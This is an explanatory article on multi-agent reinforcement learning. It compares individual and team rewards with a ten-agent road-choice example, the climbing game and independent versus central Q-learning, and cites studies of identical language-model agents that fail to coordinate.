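# Individual and shared objectives in multi-agent systems: what each agent should optimise

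## What an agent optimises, controls, sees and learns from

A multi-agent system is a physical or virtual environment in which several agents make decisions that affect one another. Examples include a fleet of warehouse robots, a market of trading programs, and a team of language models working on the same problem. The designer of such a system has to decide whether each agent should seek the best outcome for itself, for the whole group, or for some blend of the two. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, the field that studies how such agents can learn by trial and error, expresses this choice as a reward, a number that each agent is trained to increase.

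Other features of the design do not determine what each agent optimises. One controller can run agents with different goals, and agents can share a goal even if they train separately.

### Reinforcement learning with one agent

An agent in reinforcement learning repeatedly observes the state of its environment, meaning the facts that affect what can happen next, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it has observed. An episode is a sequence of these steps from start to finish, and the return is the sum of its rewards. If later rewards should count for less, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks them, and the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Because chance affects the rewards, the objective is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

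*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) illustrates this with a Mars rover returning to base. A steep slope is equally likely to get it there at once, for a reward of 10, or destroy it, for a reward of −10, so the expected return is zero. A longer route gives a reward of −1 each day and has about a 30% chance of leaving the rover stuck, for a reward of −3, but otherwise ends in the same reward of 10. The longer route has a higher expected return, and an agent that tries both routes often enough can learn to take it, even though the first day brings only a negative reward.

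### Markov games and Dec-POMDPs

When several agents act at once, the next state depends on their joint action, the combination of all their actions at that step. Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proposed modelling this case as a Markov game, a model from game theory. A Markov game has a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the joint action. Each agent tries to maximise its own expected discounted sum of rewards.

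This definition allows any relationship between the reward functions. They may be opposed, as in chess, or identical, or something in between. Littman's experiment used a two-player soccer game on a small grid, in which one player's gain was always the other's loss, and he noted that this restriction ruled out the study of cooperation. He also pointed out that a single agent in a fixed environment always has a policy that no other policy beats, but many Markov games have no such policy, because a policy's performance depends on what the other agents do.

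The same task can have different rewards. In a test environment that Albrecht and colleagues use throughout their book, robots move about a grid to collect apples, and some apples need two or more robots side by side. One version gives every robot a point whenever any robot collects an apple. Another rewards only the robots that took part, so they have reason to race each other to the easy apples but still need help with the hard ones.

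The decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) is the standard model for agents that all share one reward but each see only part of the state. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it as consisting of the agents, the states, an action set for each agent, the transition function, a single reward function R(s, a) of the state and the joint action, a set of possible observations for each agent, a function that gives the probability of those observations, and a horizon or discount factor. A solution is one local policy per agent, which maps that agent's own history of actions and observations to its next action. The policy uses the history because a single observation seldom reveals the state.

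A common goal does not make such a problem easy. Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Multi-agent RL Cooperative Case*, ranks the fully cooperative case among the easier ones because the team can be treated as one big agent, but adds that this view is not quite right unless the agents communicate fully. Amato reports that, in the worst case, the time to solve a fully observed single-agent problem optimally grows polynomially with its size, whereas for a Dec-POMDP it grows essentially doubly exponentially.

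The Dec-POMDP differs from Littman's model in that its agents share a reward and have only a partial view. Either feature can occur without the other. Albrecht and colleagues treat both models as special cases of the partially observable stochastic game, in which agents have limited views and can have any rewards.

### Ten agents and two roads

We can compare designs numerically using a small example based on a problem that the economist Arthur Pigou described in 1920. Ten agents must each get from A to B, and they all choose their roads at the same time. The wide road takes 10 minutes however many agents use it, while the narrow road takes k minutes when k agents use it.

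The k agents on the narrow road spend k minutes each, which makes k² in all. The other 10 − k spend 10 minutes each. Total time is therefore

k² + 10(10 − k) = k² − 10k + 100 = (k − 5)² + 75.

The squared term is never negative and is zero at k = 5, so the best split is five agents on each road, for a total of 75 minutes.

| Agents on the narrow road (k) | Minutes for each agent there | Minutes for each agent on the wide road | Total minutes |
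|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 91 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 76 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 75 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | 76 |
| 8 | 8 | 10 | 84 |
| 9 | 9 | 10 | 91 |
| 10 | 10 | – | 100 |

Now suppose that each agent has an individual reward, which counts only its own outcome, here minus its own travel time. When k agents are on the narrow road, an agent that switches to it from the wide road takes k + 1 minutes instead of 10, so it gains whenever k is 8 or less. At the best split, with k = 5, any agent on the wide road could cut its trip from 10 minutes to 6 by switching. Agents keep gaining by switching until nine are on the narrow road, when the tenth agent's trip takes 10 minutes on either road. No agent can gain by switching at k = 9, where the total travel time is 81 + 10 = 91 minutes, or at k = 10, where it is 100. The total when agents act selfishly is therefore up to a third higher than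 at the best split.

The loss comes from minutes that the switching agent does not count. Its own time changes by (k + 1) − 10, but each of the k agents already on the narrow road also loses a minute. The total changes by

(k + 1) − 10 + k = 2k − 9,

which is negative only up to k = 4. An agent that counted everyone's minutes would stop switching once five were on the narrow road, and an agent that counts its own goes on until there are nine.

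A team reward measures the group's outcome and goes in full to every agent. Here it would be minus the total time. With this reward, no agent gains by leaving the five-five split, because a move in either direction raises the total to 76. From any other split, some agent can improve the reward by moving. This removes the incentive problem, but the agents still have to work out who goes where. There are 252 equally good ways to choose five agents out of ten, and agents that learn separately may fail to settle on the same one.

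The best split is also unequal, since five agents arrive in 5 minutes and five in 10. If they took turns over many days, each would average 7.5 minutes, which is less than any of them takes in the selfish outcome. But on any given day, an agent due to take the wide road could save 4 minutes by cheating. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all would be better off if none did.

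### Four choices that often run together

The road game changed only whose outcomes count in the reward, but "the group's outcome" can itself be defined in several ways. If the team reward were minus the travel time of the slowest agent, it would be the same for the best and worst arrangements, because the slowest trip takes 10 minutes at every possible split.

*s$^3$* (2026), a method for training teams of language-model agents, defines a team's success S as 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The reward is S × (1 − 0.25c), where c is the fraction of its text allowance that the team used. A team that succeeds using half its allowance gets 0.875, while a team that fails gets 0, even if it gives up early. The paper rejects the sum of the agents' individual successes because it would favour larger teams merely for their size. It argues that an average would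 encourage agents to solve the problem separately and then argue until they reach a consensus.

Who picks the actions is a separate question from what objective they serve. A central controller, a single decision-maker that chooses the joint action, could send five agents down each road, for a total of 75 minutes. But the controller has whatever objective its designer writes. If the designer counts only the first agent's time, the controller will put that agent alone on the narrow road. That agent arrives in 1 minute and the other nine take 10 minutes each, for a total of 91. The total is the same when there is no controller and nine selfish drivers take the narrow road.

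More information would not help the selfish drivers either. Suppose the agents set out one after another, and each sees how many have already taken the narrow road. An agent that counts only its own time still takes it, because the narrow road never takes more than 10 minutes however many follow, and the total is again 91 or 100. Agents with the team reward and the same view can reduce the total to 75, because the first five take the narrow road and the rest see this and take the other road.

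What the agents see affects how much the choice between central and separate control matters. Albrecht and colleagues observe that if every agent sees the full state, each can hold a copy of a central policy, work out the whole joint action and carry out its own part. Central and separate control then give the same behaviour. This may not be possible when the agents see different things, because a local policy cannot depend on what its agent never observed.

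Amato distinguishes the agent from the algorithm that trains it, which helps clarify what signal updates the agent. In these models, a policy does not take the reward as an input. The agent acts on its observations alone and can continue to act where no reward exists. The algorithm uses the reward to judge which policies are better. An independent learner learns from its own experience and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Its training algorithm has only that agent's observations and actions and the reward. In central training with separate execution, the algorithm can use information from all the agents during training, and each agent then acts on its own observations.

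Two systems can therefore have the same reward but different learning signals. Many methods turn a team reward into something more specific to each agent, for example a difference reward, which is the group's outcome minus what it would have been had this agent taken a default action. *Avalon-M1* (2026) instead trains every agent in a team of language models on one collective advantage, a measure of how much better the team's attempt did than a baseline, without estimating each agent's contribution. According to the same paper, other projects with a shared outcome compute an advantage for each agent or each turn, or train only the agent that plans the work.

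*Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams* (Wang, Damani and colleagues, 2022) already classifies systems separately by their rewards and by how they learn. The table below compares four common arrangements on all four choices.

| Arrangement | Whose outcomes count in the reward | Who picks the actions | What the decision-maker sees | What signal updates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learners with individual reward | The agent's own | Each agent | Its own observations | Its own reward, set against its own experience |
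| Independent learners with team reward | The whole group's | Each agent | Its own observations | The team reward, set against its own experience |
| Central training with separate execution | Usually the group's, though individual rewards are possible | Each agent | Its own observations | A signal that the algorithm computes with information from all agents |
| Central controller | Whatever the designer combines into one number, usually the group's total | The controller | The observations of all agents | The combined reward, set against the joint action |

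The first two rows differ only in one cell and the part of the signal that follows from it, but in the road game that difference determines whether agents have an incentive to crowd the narrow road or to share it. Combining the rewards, as in the last row, can be difficult. A controller that learns by ordinary single-agent methods needs one reward, and if the agents' rewards are identical, any of them will do. If they differ, Albrecht and colleagues suggest the sum as one option for a designer who wants the highest total welfare. They add that if the designer instead wants an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent would gain by changing its policy alone, there may be no way to combine the rewards that leads to it.

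### Whom the agents work for

The right reward depends on the principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf the agents act. Suppose first that the ten agents are vans owned by one delivery firm. The firm pays for every minute of driving, so it wants the lowest possible total, which is 75 minutes, and a total of 91 is a worse result. The vans should therefore learn the five-five split, though getting them to learn it may be difficult.

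The firm might nevertheless reward each van for its own speed, perhaps because that is easier to measure. Its agents then have partial goals but serve a single principal, which is common in practice. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) describes a design of this kind for office work. A manager agent's reward follows the client's goals, with weights on time, cost and quality and penalties for broken constraints. A worker's reward may cover only the timely completion of its own tasks, so the worker may put those tasks ahead of the project. If the manager and all the workers had the same reward, the model would reduce to a Dec-POMDP.

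Wang and colleagues find the same pattern in traffic control, where each signal is rewarded for keeping the queue short at its own junction, although the city-wide goal is to reduce average travel time. In their view, local rewards speed up learning but can induce selfish behaviour that keeps the system from its best result.

Individual rewards can be the better choice even when agents share a goal. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) compared individual and shared rewards on drone fleets with a common mission. Individual rewards gave better performance at all five task densities and held up better as the area grew. The paper's explanation is that in a larger fleet a shared reward leaves it unclear whether a particular drone helped, while an individual reward gives each drone a clear goal. The gap was smaller where rewards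 were easy to earn, which fits that explanation.

Individual rewards plausibly work well where one drone's success seldom comes at another's expense, but this is not a general case for them. In the road game, the individual and shared objectives conflict at the sixth van on the narrow road, so a clearer signal would only bring the vans to the wrong split sooner.

Now suppose the ten vehicles are private cars with ten different owners. At the best split, a car on the wide road would save its owner 4 minutes by switching to the narrow road, and would delay each of the five owners already there by one minute. Total travel time is therefore one minute lower if the car stays on the wide road. But its owner may never have agreed to lose those 4 minutes, and a designer who gives the car the team reward has made that decision on the owner's behalf.

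*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar cooperative setting, in which each agent has its own reward function, which it may keep private, and the common objective is the average of the agents' rewards. For the ten cars, this objective again leads to the five-five split, with an average of 7.5 minutes. The average settles what the group should do only if the owners accept that one person's lost time can be offset by another's saved time. They might well accept this if they take turns on the wide road, but refuse if the same five always get it.

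The firm's vans, with their partial goals, look the same on the road as the private cars. The rewards and the totals of 91 or 100 are also the same. But the firm can change its vans' reward right away and keep the whole saving, while the ten owners would first have to agree on how to share it.

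## Independent learners and why they miscoordinate

Once the delivery firm has given its vans the team reward, they must still learn the five-five split. The simplest approach is to make each van an independent learner. This requires no communication and can use any single-agent algorithm, but it can fail even when every agent has the same goal.

### Independent Q-learning

In Q-learning, a standard method for a single agent, the agent keeps a table of Q-values. Each Q-value estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state and choosing the best-rated actions afterwards. In independent Q-learning, agent i's table covers only its own actions, so an entry has the form Qᵢ(s, aᵢ).

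At each step, the agent observes the state s and picks an action. Usually this is the action with the highest Q-value, but now and then it is a random one, so that the agent keeps exploring. The agent then receives a reward r, sees the next state s′ and updates one entry of its table:

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + α [r + γ maxᵤ Qᵢ(s′, u)].

The bracket is a fresh estimate of the return, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action u in the next state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards this estimate. If α is 0.1, an entry of −80 and a fresh estimate of −75 give a new entry of −79.5.

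Independent learners keep small tables because each agent stores values only for its own actions. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, give the example of seven agents with six actions each. Together, the agents store 42 values per state, whereas a table of joint actions would need 6⁷, or 279,936.

For a single agent, Q-learning converges to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action and lowers α at a suitable rate. The proof assumes a stationary environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same chances of each reward and each next state. Other learners break this assumption. Consider one van with the team reward. If four of the other nine vans use the narrow road, joining them gives a total of 75 minutes, and taking the wide road gives 76. Once a fifth van learns to use the narrow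 road, joining gives 76 and taking the wide road gives 75. The better choice has changed even though the roads are the same, so this van's Q-values are out of date. When it corrects them and switches roads, it changes the environment for the other nine.

Exploration makes this worse. If each van explores in 10% of rounds, the chance that at least one of the ten explores in a given round is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A van that sees a worse total cannot tell whether a teammate was exploring or has permanently changed its policy.

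Learning can still settle without the guarantee. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied agents that repeatedly play the same one-step game for a shared reward. They concluded that independent Q-learners almost surely reach an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one, if exploration fades slowly enough for the agents to keep trying every action.

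### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier's climbing game has two agents with three actions each. One agent picks the row, the other picks the column, and both receive the number in that cell.

| | Column a | Column b | Column c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11. But early in training each agent acts more or less at random, and an independent learner's Q-value for an action averages over its partner's actions. For the row agent, action a averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33, action b averages −5.67 and action c averages 1.67. The column agent's average is also highest for c, so both agents start to favour c, which yields a payoff of 5 when both choose it.

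In Claus and Boutilier's experiment, the row agent then switched to b because it yielded 6 instead of 5 while the column agent stayed on c. After that switch, the column agent found that b yielded 7 instead of 6 and switched too. The pair stayed there, short of the best joint action. If the column agent mixes only a and b, the row agent does better with a only when its partner chooses a at least 47% of the time (37/78, from the payoffs above). Exploration leads the partner to choose a far less often than that, and even less often as training goes on.

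Observing the partner's actions does not help much if the agent still averages over them. Claus and Boutilier also tested joint-action learners, which observe both agents' actions and keep a value for each pair. Such an agent can have the payoff of 11 in its table, but it rates each of its own actions by the average value given how its partner has behaved so far. It performed much like an independent learner. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found the same problem in methods that train a policy with a critic, a learned estimate of value. Even a critic that takes both agents' actions as input gives each policy the same expected update as separate critics do.

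*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif and Atif, 2026) tested this in a game in which two predators chase two prey on a grid. Predators that learned a table of values for their joint actions, but averaged those values over the partner's possible actions, coordinated no more than independent learners. When both predators instead took the joint action with the highest value, the time to make two captures fell from 40.8 steps to 23.7 in one setting, with fast prey on a small grid. The change did not help in any setting on a larger grid, where in most cases the predators had never tried the joint action with the highest value in their table.

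Larger teams can face a harder version of the climbing game. In a version from *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), n agents each earn n if all of them choose a, nothing if only some do, and n/2 if none does. If two agents choose at random among three actions, a earns as much on average as either alternative. Each additional agent doubles the average payoff of the alternatives relative to a, so with ten agents each alternative earns 256 times as much as a.

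### Discounting a partner's mistakes

Many of the penalties of −30 in early training happen because the partner is exploring, so a learner might do better by giving bad results less weight. Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller proposed in 2000, gives them no weight at all. It raises an estimate after a better result and never lowers it. In the climbing game, action a ends up with a value of 11 and b with 7, so both agents choose a.

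This optimism fails when rewards depend on chance. Suppose joint action (b, b) gave a reward of 14 half the time and nothing otherwise. Its average reward would still be 7, but an optimistic learner would value b at 14 and prefer it to a.

Hysteretic Q-learning is a compromise by Matignon and colleagues. It uses the ordinary update with a learning rate α when the fresh estimate is at least as high as the old entry, and with a smaller rate β when it is lower. Suppose that α is ten times β and the partner still acts at random. The value of a then settles near the point Q where the upward and downward steps balance:

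10(11 − Q) = (Q + 30) + Q, so Q ≈ 6.67.

The same calculation for the row agent's other actions puts a first:

| Row agent's action | Ordinary average | Hysteretic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| a | −6.33 | 6.67 |
| b | −5.67 | 4.76 |
| c | 1.67 | 4.17 |

The column agent's estimates also put a first, so the pair can find the 11.

Matignon and colleagues ran 500 trials of each method, using exploration schedules they had tuned for that method. Plain independent Q-learning reached the best joint action in 16% of trials, and hysteretic Q-learning reached it in every trial. When the payoff for (b, b) was random, the fully optimistic method succeeded in 7% of trials. The hysteretic method succeeded in 82% of trials under that condition, but in none when every payoff was random.

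Lenient learning, by Panait and colleagues, reduces an agent's optimism over time. The agent ignores most low rewards at first, when its partner is mainly exploring, and ignores fewer of them for an action the more often it has chosen that action. This adds a second schedule to tune alongside the one for exploration, and Matignon and colleagues judged the method too difficult to tune for their comparison. Neither method gives an agent a direct way to tell a partner's mistake from bad luck.

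### Having the same goal and choosing as a unit

Even agents that know all the payoffs can face a coordination problem. In Hi-Lo, two players each choose H or L without communicating. Both get 2 if both choose H, 1 if both choose L, and nothing if their choices differ. Gold and Colman (2018) report in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that almost everyone who plays it chooses H.

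Standard game theory cannot explain why a player would choose H. A rational player should choose H if she expects the other to choose H, and L if she expects L. The other player is in the same position, so neither has a basis for expecting H. Making the players care about each other does not help. Their payoffs are equal in every outcome, so a weighted sum of the two, λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ, is the same as either payoff alone. A team reward has the same limitation.

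Against a partner who chooses at random, H is worth 1 on average and L only ½, but Gold and Colman reject this as a proof that a player should choose H. If the argument were sound, the partner would also follow it and choose H for certain, which contradicts the assumption that the partner chooses at random.

However, the averages do describe learning agents that begin by acting at random, so independent Q-learners will tend to find H in Hi-Lo. The same averaging leads them away from the best outcome in the climbing game, so their success in Hi-Lo comes from its payoffs and doesn't show that they can coordinate.

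The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed theories of team reasoning to explain the choice of H. In these theories, a player can ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?". In Gold and Sugden's *Theories of Team Agency* (2007), the basic form of this reasoning requires common knowledge that every member identifies with the group, that every member wants to maximise the same payoff U, and that one combination of actions is uniquely best for U. Each member then does her part of that combination.

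Gold and Sugden use the prisoner's dilemma to show that this differs from a change of payoffs. In their version, each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets nothing. Each therefore gains by defecting whatever the other does. If both players instead receive the average of their two payoffs, each gets 8 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect and 5 if they differ. Neither now gains by defecting if the other cooperates, but the game is a form of Hi-Lo, and two players who each ask separately what to do may still both defect and get 6.

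A team reasoner also has to consider whether the others think the same way. For Bacharach, that depends on how each person happens to see the situation. Suppose that each player reasons as a team member with probability ω and otherwise defects. With the averaged payoffs, a plan for team members to cooperate is worth

8ω² + 10ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)² = 6 − 2ω + 4ω²,

which beats the 6 from both defecting only if ω is above one half.

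*Cooperation fairness and team reasoning* reports a consensus among team-reasoning theorists that no other change of payoffs could credibly have the same effect. A designer of artificial agents doesn't need a psychologically credible change and could simply add a reward for H, but only if the designer already knows that H is best. In the road game, even perfect team reasoners would need a convention, such as letting vans 1 to 5 take the narrow road, because none of the 252 best arrangements stands out.

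### Independent steps towards a shared goal

Independent learners can do better when they change their behaviour gradually. A policy-gradient method gives each policy parameters θ, which set the probability of each action, and changes them slightly in the direction that raises the expected return J. Peshkin, Kim and colleagues (2014) proved in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* that agents with a shared reward and separate parameters can apply this method independently and still make exactly the same update as a joint learner with the same policies.

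The proof rests on the fact that agents acting separately choose a joint action with a probability that is the product of their own probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

ln π(a) = ln π₁(a₁) + ln π₂(a₂) + … + ln πₙ(aₙ).

Only the term for agent k depends on θₖ, so the other terms disappear from its gradient:

∂J/∂θₖ = E[R × Σₜ ∂ ln πₖ(aₖ(t) | hₖ(t)) / ∂θₖ],

where R is the team's return and hₖ(t) is what agent k has observed up to step t. Agent k can estimate this from its own actions and observations and the shared reward. Each agent's environment still changes as the others learn, but if all the agents take sufficiently small steps along their exact gradients, the expected group outcome rises until the gradient is zero. In practice, agents estimate their gradients from samples, and their teammates' actions add noise to the team reward. Independent PPO, a widely used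 method of this kind, nevertheless does well on some cooperative benchmarks.

The climb may end at a local optimum, where no small change helps. Peshkin and colleagues show that every strict equilibrium, in which any agent that changed its policy alone would do worse, is a local optimum. The outcome with a reward of 7 in the climbing game is an example. From a random start, the first gradient step also makes both agents more likely to choose c, because it depends on the same averages as before.

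One agent's choices can also stop another from learning. Peshkin and colleagues describe a game in which the first agent can take a safe branch worth 5 or a risky one. On the risky branch, both agents get 10 if their next actions match and lose 10 if they do not. If the second agent picks each action at least a quarter of the time, the risky branch is worth at most 5 on average, so the first agent has no reason to take it. On the safe branch, the second agent's choice does not affect the reward, so the second agent never learns to commit to one action.

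The road game has a similar stopping point. Suppose all ten vans have the team reward and start with the same probability p of taking the narrow road. If one van switches to that road, the expected total changes by 18p − 9, which is negative below p = ½ and positive above it. All ten vans therefore move to p = ½, where the gradient is zero. The number on the narrow road then varies around five, and the expected total is 77.5 minutes instead of 75. With exact gradients, identical vans would stay there. A small difference between two vans, perhaps from sampling noise, is enough to push one towards the narrow road and the other towards the wide one.

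### Potential games and selfish convergence

Selfish agents can also converge. In a potential game, there is a single function of the joint action, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as an agent's own reward whenever that agent alone switches. With a team reward, the potential is the team reward itself. In the road game with individual rewards, the potential is minus

P(k) = (1 + 2 + … + k) + 10(10 − k).

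When a van joins k others on the narrow road, P changes by (k + 1) − 10, which is the change in that van's own travel time. Selfish vans therefore reduce P, even though none of them is trying to:

| Vans on the narrow road (k) | P(k) | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 65 | 75 |
| 8 | 56 | 84 |
| 9 | 55 | 91 |
| 10 | 55 | 100 |

P is lowest at nine or ten vans, which are also the arrangements in which no selfish van gains by switching. If the vans switch one at a time, and only when they gain, they must eventually reach one of these arrangements, because every switch lowers P and there are finitely many arrangements. But as *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) points out, someone has to schedule the turns, so this is not independent learning.

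Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, removed the need for agents to take turns. They extended potential games to environments with many states and proved that independent policy-gradient learners converge to an equilibrium there. Later work made convergence faster. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) showed that agents are in effect increasing the potential when they independently use the natural policy gradient, which rescales each step to suit the policy. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, proved that such agents come within ε of an equilibrium in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, where the best earlier bound was 1/ε². Their result assumes that each agent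 can evaluate its policy exactly.

These theorems cover both kinds of van, but convergence is useful only if the potential measures something the designer wants. If ten selfish vans start with the same probability p of taking the narrow road, each expects to save 9 − 9p minutes by taking it. That saving is positive for every p below 1, so all ten learn to take the narrow road and the total rises to 100 minutes, the worst possible result.

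### Identical agents, identical choices

Language-model agents are often copies of one model with nearly the same instructions, and they may choose at the same moment without learning from one another. Ten identical vans that choose this way could fail to coordinate even with the team reward. If all ten are on the wide road, each can work out that moving alone to the narrow road would cut the total from 100 minutes to 91. If they all move, the total is still 100, and each can work out that moving back alone would reduce it.

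Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, observed a similar pattern. In each group, 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna each had one job to submit to either server A, which could process six jobs per round, or server B, which could process two. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose A, the ten that A rejected then chose B, and the remaining eight returned to A. This happened in all 12 groups. When the agents could not see the counts, they finished sooner.

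Agents can make the same choices even when they have nothing to compete for. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started building a game together at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, agents could build anything impressive, and over half chose either a ray tracer, which renders images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Anthropic attributes this to a tendency for agents with the same model and similar contexts to act alike, even when they have many options. It expects more variety in real deployments, where agents will have different backgrounds.

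Ezaki and colleagues tested this explanation more directly. In their main experiment, server A had failed and recovered. Nine agents still had jobs to complete with one round left, and all saw the same record of a successful request to A. The servers could complete eight jobs between them, for example if seven agents chose A and two chose B. With four of the five models tested, nearly every agent chose A, and the groups completed about six jobs. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the agents instead favoured the smaller server and completed 4.88 jobs.

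The agents probably crowded at A because they all had the same input and so the same probability of choosing A. Each agent was pursuing only its own job, but this does not explain the crowding. If the other eight agents chose A, an agent would have a six-in-nine chance of success there and would be certain to succeed at B. Nine agents that choose independently with the same probability can complete at most 7.40 jobs on average, which they do when each has about a 74% chance of choosing A. This limit would also apply to agents with a team reward.

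Giving the agents different information improved results with some models. Ezaki and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a number without saying what it was for. When the numbers differed, average completions rose from 6.00 to 7.25 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.04 to 7.25 with Gemini. When all nine agents had the same number, the averages were 5.12 with Sol and 5.50 with Gemini, although the overall share of requests to A was almost unchanged. The numbers had little or no effect with Luna or Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, where the agents kept choosing A almost every time.

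An explicit rule worked for Haiku as well. Each agent received a random number between 0 and 1 and was told to choose B if the number was below 0.22 and A otherwise. Sol and Haiku followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. They fell short of eight because the number of agents who drew below 0.22 varied from group to group. To complete all eight every time, something would have to assign particular agents to each server.

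## Central controllers and what they cost

A central controller chooses the joint action, assigning each van to a road, so no van has to predict what the others will do. Amato points out that any single-agent method will work if the team counts as one agent, whose action is the joint action and whose observation is everything the team observes. Q-learning keeps the same update, but its table has an entry for each joint action.

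In the climbing game, the controller's table has nine entries, one for each cell. A penalty of −30 lowers only the entry for the cell that produced it, so the entry for both agents choosing a still reaches 11. Once the controller has tried every cell often enough, it picks a for both agents.

The controller can also handle the 252 equally good arrangements in the road game by picking any one of them and telling each van its part. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns that this solution does not carry over to agents that choose separately. Suppose each van has a copy of the controller's table, picks one of the 252 best arrangements at random and follows its own part. Each van then takes the narrow road half the time, whatever the others do. The chance that exactly five take it is 252/1,024, or about 25%, and the expected total is again 77.5 minutes.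 Even with the controller's table, the vans need a shared rule for breaking ties.

### The number of joint actions

Ten vans with two roads have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, joint actions, whereas ten separate tables would hold only 20 values between them. The gap widens quickly when each agent has more options, such as staying put or moving in one of four directions on a grid:

| Agents with five moves each | Values per state in separate tables | Joint actions per state |
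|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 25 |
| 4 | 20 | 625 |
| 10 | 50 | 9,765,625 |
| 20 | 100 | about 95 trillion |

*Efficient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning by Planning* (2024) reports about 10⁴² joint actions for a task in the video game StarCraft with 27 units to control. The board game Go, a hard problem for a single agent, has about 300 actions.

De Kock, Pretorius and Shock (2025), in *Is an Exponentially Growing Action Space Really That Bad?*, tested how much this growth matters on modern hardware. They trained a central controller and independent learners with versions of the same algorithm, PPO. In the climbing game, only the controller escaped the inferior outcome. The same happened in a similar game for larger teams, if the controller had enough training. The controller was still competitive on a simple food-gathering benchmark, but on larger warehouse and StarCraft-style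 benchmarks it learned too slowly from its experience and needed too much memory. De Kock and colleagues concluded that central controllers are effective only at small scale.

The growth is less severe if the designer knows something about the problem's structure. In the road game, the total depends only on how many vans take the narrow road, so a controller that treats the vans as interchangeable compares 11 options instead of 1,024. Coordination graphs exploit a more general kind of structure by representing the team's value as a sum of terms that each depend on a few agents. The controller can then find the best joint action without listing every joint action. But Amato notes that some value functions cannot be split up this way.

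The controller can instead choose for one agent at a time, taking into account the choices already made. With ten vans and two roads, it then considers 20 options in all. It still has to evaluate partial assignments, and a table of their values would have 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 entries. The saving therefore depends on a neural network that can estimate values for assignments the controller has never tried.

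### Independent and central learning in a predator-prey game

The predator-prey study by Atif and colleagues shows the drawbacks a larger table can have even with two agents on a team. Two predators and two prey moved on a grid of 5×5 or 8×8 cells, and each could choose from five moves. Atif and colleagues varied which side was faster and whether running used up stamina, which gave six settings per grid. Agents trained for 200,000 episodes in each setting, with ten random seeds. An episode ended after two captures or 200 steps.

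Independent and central Q-learning usually differ in several ways at once, so the study added two variants. One gives independent learners the team reward, and the other keeps the central table but has both predators act on the best joint action:

| Method | Reward | Values stored per state | How a predator picks its move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | Its own | 5 for each agent | Its own best move |
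| Independent Q-learning with team reward | Sum for the team | 5 for each agent | Its own best move |
| Central Q-learning | Sum for the team | 25 for the team | The move with the best average over its partner's moves |
| Joint-execution central Q-learning | Sum for the team | 25 for the team | Its part of the best joint action |

Only the joint-execution variant is a full central controller, since under the other methods each predator still picks its own move.

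Central Q-learning did worse than independent Q-learning both as predator and as prey. The difference was statistically significant in 22 of 24 comparisons on the small grid and in all 24 on the large one. Central predators took up to 18.2 more steps to make two captures, and central prey survived up to 24.4 fewer steps. When both sides used the same method and moved at equal speed on the small grid, the team reward lengthened the chase by 3.3 steps and the joint table added another 4.3. Training five times longer on that grid roughly doubled the gap between the two methods.

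The study also measured coordination directly, because a fast capture does not show that predators worked together. A pair counted as coordinated if it gained more from hunting together than its members did with random partners, and if it flanked prey or caught them together more often than random predators did. Central Q-learning predators never met this standard. Independent ones narrowly met it in two settings on the small grid, but the effect disappeared when the agents stopped making occasional random moves. Most pairs ended up at the same prey because both predators had chased it from the same side.

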